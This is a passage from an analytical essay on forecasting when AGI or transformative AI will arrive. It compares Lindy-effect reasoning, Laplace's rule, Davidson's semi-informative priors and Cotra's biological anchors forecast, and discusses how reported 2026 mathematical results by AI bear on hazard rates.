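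Ord writes that individual animals of many insect, rodent and frog species show the effect over much of their lives, because so many die young. Humans past infancy show the opposite.

Evidence from human institutions provides little support for the effect. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that their hazard rate stayed roughly constant with age, with a half-life of about ten years. Earlier studies of other businesses had often found that young firms were more likely to close. Some of the difference may come from how death was defined, since 45 percent of the deaths Daepp and colleagues counted were mergers and acquisitions and fewer than 5 percent were bankruptcies.

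*Exponential reign lengths revealed and explained*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, reports that Chinese emperors' reigns also ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911. The reign of an emperor who had ruled for thirty years was as likely to end in the next year as that of a new emperor. By contrast, Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 premodern states whose risk of ending rose steeply over roughly their first two centuries.

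Software is more favorable to the effect. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) cites evidence that older code is more stable.

Mathematical conjectures are a closer comparison for AI milestones, because each is a stated goal that people try to reach. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) lists 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled by January 2012. A constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year fitted the data reasonably well, but there were too few cases to rule out a rate that changes over time. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, uses a similar list and the Kaplan–Meier method to include the open conjectures. A constant rate again fitted closely, with a half-life of 117 years.

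There could still be a Lindy effect that these lists don't show. Conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous, so the lists probably leave out most of the easy ones. That would be like starting the table of 100 problems at year 20, when the hazard rate has almost stopped falling. The number of mathematicians also grew, probably at least as fast as the world's population. This would have raised the hazard rate, while the easier conjectures being settled first lowered it.

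If the rate is constant, the years already spent waiting should not affect the forecast, which is easy to forget. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41 percent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Their figure matches a 1 percent chance per year over the 53 years since a 1971 paper posed the problem. But they knew the problem was still open at the start of 2012, and at 1 percent a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 13 years was only about 12 percent.

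### Old milestones and hard milestones

The mixture argument gives good reason to think that a milestone still unmet after decades is harder than most. People who name milestones can't tell in advance which ones are hard, and the easy ones are reached first. The Lindy effect therefore supports some of the pessimism about transformative AI, at least as a starting point.

A long wait is much stronger evidence that transformative AI isn't easy than that it is extremely hard. If it had a 20 percent chance of arriving in each year since 1956, the chance of waiting seventy years without it would be less than one in five million. But a seventy-year wait is only about 1.4 times as likely with a yearly chance of half a percent as with 1 percent. The record therefore rules out the most optimistic beliefs of the 1950s but does little to distinguish among a wide range of others.

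Measuring the effect requires many comparable cases. Paleontologists have thousands of fossil genera, but there is only one wait for transformative AI, so the mixture of easy and hard cases exists only in the forecaster's beliefs. The size of the effect then depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to annual chances near zero. Someone certain that the annual chance was always at least 1 percent would never have a median further wait above 69 years, however long the wait had already been. This is close to Caves's objection that Gott's rule works only for people who don't know the time scale.

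The effect also weakens as people learn directly how hard a problem is. Cook says that someone with evidence that a technology is in decline has to consider that evidence along with the technology's age. In the example with 100 problems, someone who learns that a forty-year-old problem is one of the easy ones should give it a 20 percent chance of being solved next year. The problem's age no longer matters because it was only evidence of the problem's type.

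A problem's age can be a poor guide to how much longer it will stay open, even when experts have worked on it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI systems have recently helped settle many of them. Scientific American reported that the systems mostly helped by searching the existing literature better, and that in many other cases they combined known theorems. Some of those problems had probably stayed open for lack of attention. But according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. The time a problem takes people is weak evidence of how long it will take a new kind of solver.

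The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so at the start of 2026 Gott's formula gave it about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled that year. A few old conjectures should be settled every year, so one unlikely event would not discredit the formula. But AI also produced hundreds of other mathematical results in 2026, which suggests that the hazard rate rose for many open problems at once, whatever their ages.

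Growing effort can cancel the Lindy effect. Suppose the yearly chance of solving a problem is proportional to the effort put into it, by some unknown factor, and that effort doubles every five years. With this exponential growth, Ord's result no longer gives a power law in time. After the first few doublings, the median further wait settles at about five years, however long the problem has been open. The power law still holds if one measures the wait in total effort instead of years, with an even chance of a solution by the time the total has doubled.

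## Hazard models with an unknown constant rate

Suppose a milestone has the same chance, p, of arriving each year, but nobody knows what p is. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to forecast in this situation. His example was someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. Davidson applied the method to AGI by treating each year since the Dartmouth workshop as a failed trial.

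Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the possible values of p gives 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened:

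P(no success in m more trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m is 1, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a record with no successes. This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

By the end of 2026, AI researchers will have gone 70 years without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4 percent, that AGI arrives in 2027. The chance rises to 12 percent by the end of 2036 and to 50 percent within 71 years.

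### Years, months and decades

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. The first counts the past decade as one failed trial and gets 2/3. The second counts it as ten failed trials, one per year, and gets 11/21, or about 0.52. Dividing the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

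The seismologists have the same evidence, but they unknowingly started with different beliefs. Before any observations, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

The choice of trial length now hardly affects the estimate for AGI. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 11 percent with ten-year trials, 12.3 percent with yearly trials and 12.5 percent with monthly ones. The choice would have mattered much more in 1956. Davidson calculated that the rule would then have given AGI an 83 percent chance of arriving within ten years with two-year trials, 91 percent with yearly trials and 99 percent with monthly ones.

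Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by replacing the chance per trial with a rate of events per year. They look for a prior that stays the same whether someone measures time in days or in centuries. The only one makes a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year as likely as a rate between 0.1 and 1. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is then

(T/(T + t))^S.

For a milestone that has never arrived, S is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1, which implies that the milestone never will arrive. This happens because the prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that a record without events can't rule them out. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary event, which changes the exponent to S + 1. With no real events, the chance of waiting at least t more years becomes T/(T + t).

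They justify the extra event by showing that Laplace's rule gives the same answer when the trials become very short. If T years contain N failed trials, the next t years contain Nt/T trials. The rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1) that none of these succeeds, which approaches T/(T + t) as N grows.

The result is exactly Gott's rule, which Ord also derived from an unknown constant rate. This agreement gives the rule less support than it seems to, because Gott's method and Sevilla and Erdil's both start from complete ignorance of the time scale and need one more assumption to get a usable answer. Sevilla and Erdil point out that adding an imaginary event has the same effect as Gott's assumption that we are observing at a random moment.

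These choices matter less as more events are observed. Sevilla and Erdil forecast the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With only the three most recent such earthquakes as data, their rule gave 62 percent and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76 percent. With the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, their rule gave 56 percent and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60 percent. AGI has never arrived, so there are no past events to narrow the gap. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when people have good reason to expect a long wait and have not been waiting for long.

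### Why Davidson rejects the uniform prior

Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial. If each year of AGI research counts as one trial, the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of building AGI within a year. They had no failures to learn from yet, but they could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

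In *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson gives the example of the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. The rule gave it a 50 percent chance of collapsing in its first year. After 19 years, the chance for the next year was still 1 in 21, which hardly anyone would believe of a modern tower. When a starting estimate is much too high, it takes many years of observations to correct it.

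Davidson thinks the plain rule can be acceptable when the record is the main reason for the forecast. He expects Christianity to last a long time mostly because it has already lasted 2,000 years. With AGI, however, even before the first failure there were good reasons to expect a long wait.

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* criticizes the uniform prior on more general grounds. Under that prior, a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 is as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes rarely succeed, so very low rates deserve more weight.

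### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson calls his alternative a "semi-informative" prior. He asks what someone should believe who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet. This person can use general knowledge about how long ambitious technologies take, but knows nothing about how AI works or what it can do. The forecast depends on four inputs:

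- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate.
- The start date is when the forecaster begins counting failures.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power.

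After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v).

In this formula, the forecaster starts with v successes in vN imaginary trials, a success rate of 1/N. Adding n real failures changes the rate to v/(vN + n), which simplifies to the formula above. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Virtual successes (v), the least familiar of the four, determine how much a run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another might be biased either way. Both have a 1/2 chance of landing heads on the first toss, but ten tails in a row should change our estimate only for the second coin. The fair coin has a very large v and the unknown coin has a small one.

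For a project with a first-trial probability of 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the estimate to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson considers the first update unreasonably large and the last unreasonably small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. This is a judgment about which updates look sensible, and Sevilla and Erdil would like a more rigorous argument for it. The choice of v matters most in the very long run, because after enough failures the first-trial probability stops mattering and survival follows the power law of the Lindy effect, with α equal to v.

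With one virtual success, the first-trial probability translates easily into a waiting time. For example, a probability of 1/300 gives even odds of success within the first 299 trials.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes. The values below are chances per calendar year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
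|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
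| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he listed eleven successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes makes research look easier than it is, so he also made a more cautious estimate. He gave a field like AI a 25 percent chance of reaching a central goal within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. The optimistic estimate, 1/50, corresponds to a 50 percent chance within 50 years.

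The second class checks whether the same reasoning would give implausible results for other technologies. Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high first-trial probability, the model would predict several transformations every few decades. He expected fewer than one every two decades, so the first-trial probability had to be fairly low.

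For the third class, he assumed that two developments in history had transformed society as much as AGI would, and that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress. The chance of AGI in a given year should be lower than the chance of some development on that scale. The fourth estimate comes from the list of conjectures with a half-life of 117 years, which implies a chance of about 1/170 a year.

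Davidson combined these by judgment, without a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

### What seventy failures change

If the first-trial probability is the central value of 1/300, with one virtual success and yearly trials starting after 1956, then after 70 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. Under Laplace's rule it is 1/72, about five times as high.

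Of the 370 in the denominator, 300 comes from the starting belief and only 70 from the record, so seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance by about a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, the same record reduces it by 97 percent, from 1/2 to 1/72.

Failures are informative only if they are surprising. The table shows, for different first-trial probabilities, how likely seventy failures were initially and what the forecaster should believe after seeing them.

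| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures, as seen in 1956 | Chance for 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI are little reason to change a starting estimate of 1/300 a year, which implied an 81 percent chance of that outcome. A starting estimate of 1/2 implied only a 1.4 percent chance, so it has to change a great deal.

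In this model, the long record of failure can't be the main reason for thinking AGI is very unlikely soon. With one virtual success, a person who now puts next year's chance at 1 in 1,000 must have started at 1 in 930 in 1956. Nearly all of that skepticism predates the first failure, so it needs some other justification. Davidson draws the same conclusion about his own forecast for 2036, where a chance much below 5 percent has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

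A low first-trial probability also makes the start date matter less. Gott's rule takes its time scale from the length of the record alone, so counting from 2010 instead of 1956 cuts the median wait from 70 years to 16. In Davidson's model, a first-trial probability of 1/300 also sets the time scale, so the same change raises next year's chance only from 1/370 to 1/316.

Very early start dates can still distort the estimate. Someone might argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as an equal trial reduces Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020, from 4.2 percent to 0.22 percent. But a year in ancient Egypt saw much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted the years by progress, the years before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the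 estimate was 3.1 percent.

### The published forecasts

Davidson's final forecast combines several versions of the model. Some count only calendar years, while others count growth in research or computing power and give AGI a higher probability. He gave each version a starting weight and reduced the weights of those that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020. He also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, which becomes more likely with each failure.

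| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on counting calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high forecast also relies on late start dates, mostly 2000, which remove most of the failures. The low one uses 1956 throughout.

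Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible gives another reason to avoid a high first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that chance rises to 23 percent by 2020. With 1/10, it rises to 67 percent, because so many failures would be unlikely if AGI were possible. Davidson considers such a large change implausible.

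All these forecasts date from the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 on the assumption that it had not arrived by 2025, and his central estimate fell from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. That assumption proved correct, so 4.6 percent is now the more relevant figure.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the model counts 1957 as the "first trial" and gives it a higher chance of AGI than any later year, although nobody could have built AGI with the computers of that time. Davidson agrees that the early chances are unrealistic. To see how much this matters, he built versions in which researchers must achieve several independent things before they have AGI. In these versions, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls.

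He adjusted these versions to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 percent, as in the simple model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. The unrealistic first year therefore makes little difference to the forecast, as long as the first-trial probability gives a sensible total chance over a longer period.

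This reply depends on not knowing how many parts are still missing. Davidson considers a case where three independent parts are known to be missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each part, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if only one is missing. However, he notes that real parts are unlikely to be fully independent, since progress on one often helps with another.

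The choice of reference classes is a more serious weakness. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a review of Davidson's framework, found that the framework relies very heavily on the first-trial probability and that the subjective choice of reference classes makes a large difference to the conclusions. Davidson's reviewers suggested quite different comparisons, such as immortality, turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, but he did not work out the first-trial probabilities these would imply.

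Davidson concedes that all his arguments from reference classes are "fairly weak" and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The judgments are also too rough to distinguish between similar goals, so a slightly easier definition of AGI might get the same forecast. He replies that a forecaster can't avoid choosing a starting estimate. Laplace's rule contains one too, and that estimate is clearly wrong for AGI. This is a good reason to prefer his method to Laplace's, but not to put much trust in his estimate of 1/300. Sevilla and Erdil consider his approach a solid choice when suitable reference classes are available, and offer their own rule as a quicker one that requires fewer decisions.

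Other critics object that the trials are not alike. A reader of Davidson's later essay commented that technology improves, so AGI should become more likely each year. In the basic model, the true chance of success per trial never changes, and the forecaster's estimate of it can only fall as failures accumulate. Defining trials by research or computing power helps, because a year of rapid growth then counts as more trials than a year of slow growth, but each trial still has the same chance of success.

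Davidson replies that the inputs affect the forecast more than the assumption of a constant chance does. He expects other reasonable models with the same starting beliefs to change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive. The argument also applies only to people as uncertain as the imaginary person in isolation. Someone who has studied the technology might reasonably believe that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after, and the model can't represent that belief.

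The model also ignores visible progress. Davidson excluded it to give people a starting point they could adjust using other evidence. He acknowledges that for some people the excluded evidence is "the most important evidence we have". In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, since the best systems were still far from matching people at most things. He also says that a model like his is less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are progressing, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

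Epoch AI nevertheless concluded from the model that AGI this century is at least plausible, and that the failure to build it so far is not strong evidence against it arriving by 2036. Both conclusions still seem right, but the evidence the model leaves out has changed a great deal since 2021. In 2026 a mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI produced hundreds of other mathematical results. In the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 2026 was one more failure, which lowered the estimated chance of AGI in the following year from 1/369 to 1/370.

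## Hazard rates that change with effort and measured progress

A calendar-year model gives 2026 exactly as much weight as 1957, when only a few people worked on AI and their computers were tiny. A more general model lets the hazard rate change over time. If h(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the survival function is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole wait, and the chance that the milestone is still unmet depends only on that total. For example, ten years at 1 percent a year followed by ten at 5 percent give a total of 0.6. The chance that the milestone is still unmet after those twenty years is exp(−0.6), or about 55 percent. It falls to 50 percent when the total reaches 0.69.

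If the milestone has not been reached after T years, the chance of reaching it in the next ten years depends only on the hazard rate in those ten years. Someone who knew that rate could ignore seventy years of failure, but nobody knows it, so the failures matter as evidence about the rate.

### Counting effort instead of years

Gott's rule can be applied to anything that accumulates, including work. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much work a milestone needs, and the field has done an amount E so far. By Gott's rule, the chance that it needs at least e more is E/(E + e). If the total doubles every d years, it will be E × 2^(t/d) after t years, so

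P(no arrival within t years) = 2^(−t/d).

E cancels out, so the length of the wait so far makes no difference. If effort doubles every five years, the milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving within the next five years and a 75 percent chance within ten. The hazard rate is constant, so there is no Lindy effect, and the chance of arrival in any single year stays at about 13 percent if the milestone has not already arrived.

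The 2018 forum contributor got the same numbers by imagining a random AI researcher. If the number of people asking about AI grows in proportion to the work, most of them ask near the end of the wait, and a randomly chosen one is equally likely to be at any point in the total effort. The formula also follows, without a random asker, from Ord's argument about an unknown constant rate if the rate is measured per unit of work.

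The result depends heavily on which kind of effort the forecaster counts. Davidson used growth of 11 percent a year for AI research, based on the number of published papers. For the computing power used in the largest training runs, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI of 3.6-fold growth a year. Gott's rule then gives:

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Chance of no arrival from 2021 to 2025 |
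|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 93% |
| AI research, growing 11% a year | 10% | 65% | 59% |
| Training compute, growing 3.6-fold a year | 72% | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |

The last row is absurd because it applies Gott's rule, which gives even odds of success each time the total doubles, to computing power, which doubles about every six and a half months. Five years without AGI are enough to discredit that combination.

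Davidson avoids the problem by choosing a much lower starting probability. He counts each 1 percent rise in the total research done so far as one trial, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This suits a forecaster who can't say within several powers of ten how much research AGI needs. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at an ordinary 4.3 percent a year would get the same forecast as in the calendar-year model.

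AI research grew faster than research in an ordinary field, so each year of it contained about two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years to 2020 counted as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 would count as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per ordinary year, the extra future trials raise the estimate much more than the extra past failures lower it, so the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 percent.

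Davidson had to decide how much computing power to treat as equal to a given amount of research. Researchers at OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research doubled roughly once in that time, so he treated five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research. This gave a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by that year cost $100 million, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. His central estimate of 15 percent also includes some comparisons with biology and some later start dates.

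### A threshold somewhere in a known range

Suppose a milestone will arrive as soon as someone trains an AI with enough computing power, but nobody knows how much is enough. The amount is equally likely to fall in any of the next twelve powers of ten. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, or 0.6 of a power of ten, so covering the whole range takes twenty years.

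| Years without arrival | Powers of ten left | Chance in the next year | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5% | 10 years |
| 10 | 6 | 10% | 5 years |
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 2.5 years |

Here each year without the milestone raises the chance that it will arrive the next year, just as each empty drawer in the desk raises the chance that the letter is in the next one. This holds even if the threshold might lie outside the range.

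Gott's rule, when applied to computing power, made five years without AGI almost impossible. The threshold model gave the same outcome a 75 percent chance, because computing power covers only three of the model's twelve powers of ten in five years. A forecaster therefore needs a sensible prior as well as a sensible measure of effort.

The hazard rate is the speed of the search divided by the distance left. A tenfold mistake about where the range ends shifts the end of the search by only 1.7 years. A mistake about the speed applies to every year and can easily cause a larger error.

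### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

Her report estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. The possible answers came from biology, which is why people call the report "biological anchors". The lowest estimate was roughly the computing a human brain does while a child grows up. Davidson, using a colleague's estimate of the brain's speed, put this at 10²⁴ operations, only about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The highest was the computing done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations in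 Cotra's draft. Other estimates started from the size of the brain and varied the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn.

Cotra weighted each estimate and projected the price of computing, the money companies would spend on it, and improvements in algorithms. From these she calculated, for each year, the probability that someone could afford a large enough training run. The median year was 2052.

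In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. According to Alexander, her reasons included GPT models performing better than expected, corrections to some of her inputs (she had overestimated the price of computing in 2020), and a lower bar for transformative AI. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Part of the twelve-year change therefore came from lowering the threshold.

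Even 2040 is late compared with recent forecasts. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but they expected better algorithms to make computing about 30 percent more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how well the algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

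Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve powers of ten. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's later version of the model and got AGI in 2030.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from the same 44-fold improvement in image recognition that Davidson had used. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had also lowered the estimate, reasoning that nobody can directly optimize the training of a transformative AI before one exists. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

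Yudkowsky didn't trust the report's biological comparisons and expected a new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant. He also argued that 2050 was too late, since people would look for a faster approach if the current one was going to take that long. No such approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026, but he was probably right that 2050 was too late. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model depended on one or two guesses, mainly that computing would keep getting cheaper. He mentioned algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter most, almost as an aside.

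Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, may have made the most useful criticism, that Cotra used single values for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that showed their uncertainty. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Using a range for the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have made early dates more probable, even with the same median.

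Another objection is that having enough computing power is different from knowing what to do with it. The Wright brothers had to understand flight, and matching a bird's wingspan would not have been enough. Cotra's model estimates only when a large enough training run becomes affordable, so transformative AI could come later. Much of the progress since 2020 came from larger training runs, which supports Cotra's basic approach. The corrected date of 2030 supports it less, because Crox had five more years of data and AGI has not yet arrived to confirm that date.

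### When machines began settling conjectures

In mathematics, a hazard rate can change suddenly. In Bergal's data, each famous conjecture had about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled in a given year. Hisano and Sornette estimated 1 percent and counted 84 open conjectures in 2012. At their rate, one would be settled about every fourteen months.

In July 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomial equations that had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that other mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. For a rough comparison, suppose all three were on a list of 84 problems and nobody settled any others on the list that year. The chance of three or more solutions in one year would be 5 percent at the old rate and 99 percent at ten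 times that rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favor of the higher rate.

That calculation leaves out most of the evidence. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that the Navier–Stokes solution took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. A month later, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, almost all of which had needed only one agent each.

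Some of the results had mistakes. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day and revised 14 more. Those 17 papers are about 2 percent of the total, too few to affect the conclusion that the rate rose.

It is harder to say how much the rate rose, because Bergal's list contains conjectures that people remember, while the October results include many little-known problems. A fair comparison would count how many problems on a list fixed before 2026 had been settled a few years later, and would include the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He thought the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. That was probably accurate at the time, but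 the Jacobian conjecture was settled three months later.

At Bergal's rate, the Riemann hypothesis had a 37 percent chance of staying unresolved from 1859 to 2026, so it is unsurprising that it did. If the rate then rose to 5 percent a year, the next twenty years would add as much hazard as the previous 167. No analysis of the earlier record could have predicted that rise.

Measurements of what AI could do were more informative. In November 2025, four months after AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and others published results found with AI. Gómez-Serrano said it had taken a day or two to match what a specialist might have done in a few months. Even so, few people foresaw how much would follow, and the survey forecast for solving a Millennium-level problem was 2054.

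A forecaster can allow for a change of this kind without knowing when it will come. Suppose a milestone has a 0.6 percent chance of arriving each year under present conditions, and a 10 percent chance if conditions change. If the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that conditions will change before next year, the chance of arrival next year is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.5 percent, which is more than double the chance under present conditions.

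The change that forecasters of transformative AI discuss most is AI taking over AI research. Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model in 2023, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

### Choosing what to measure

A forecaster who can choose between counting years, papers, researchers or computing power can often find a measure that gives the date they wanted. The record only partly limits this choice. It rules out Gott's rule applied to computing power, but what happened in the five years to 2025 was only about 1.6 times as likely when counting calendar years as when counting research. Davidson averages several versions, which is better than picking one, but he set the starting weights by intuition.

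Growth in effort or computing power can also slow or stop. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that growth in computing power would start slowing in about four years. In the threshold model, if the search slows from 0.6 to 0.2 powers of ten a year when half the range is left, the yearly chance drops from 10 percent to 3.3 percent. In the effort model, if total effort has been doubling every five years and yearly effort then stays flat, the median wait rises from five years to about seven, and the wait for a 75 percent chance rises from ten years to about 22. The Lindy effect also returns, because each further year adds a smaller proportion to the total.

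Cotra's 2022 forecast already included a slowdown. It gave transformative AI a 35 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050, which implies a hazard rate of about 6.6 percent a year in the late 2030s and 2.2 percent in the 2040s. Some readers found the drop too steep. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly for decades, and that slower growth in computing would make success in any given year less likely. Governments could also force a slowdown, for example by restricting the few factories that make advanced chips. Her original report did not try to model such outside events.

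The hardest problem is that a measure can keep rising without bringing the milestone closer. Effective compute grew more than tenfold a year from 2020 to 2025 with no visible effect on economic growth, and Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires such an effect. Growth could still rise abruptly once AI passes some threshold, as AI's performance in mathematics did. But mathematics may be a poor guide, because a computer can check a proof and much other work has no comparable test. If an economic transformation also needs capable robots, or companies willing to reorganize around AI, more computing power may do little until those exist.

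A measure is more trustworthy if it has predicted earlier milestones and is clearly connected to the final one. The AI Futures Project tried to make this connection by using METR's measurements of coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. If the test tasks are easier than real programming work, the estimate will be too low and the predicted date too early.

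## When forecast dates keep moving

A predicted date that keeps moving later is not in itself a sign of error, though the speed at which it moves can be. Anyone who waits for a milestone and doesn't see it arrive has learned something, and under almost any sensible belief should then predict a later date. People who joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away usually mean that the forecasters don't know what they are talking about, but the moving date alone doesn't show that.

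### How fast a date should slip

Take the predicted date to be the median, the point by which the forecaster gives the milestone even odds of arriving. The slip rate is the number of years this date moves later per year of waiting. If h is the hazard rate, t is the present and m is the median date,

slip rate = h(t)/h(m).

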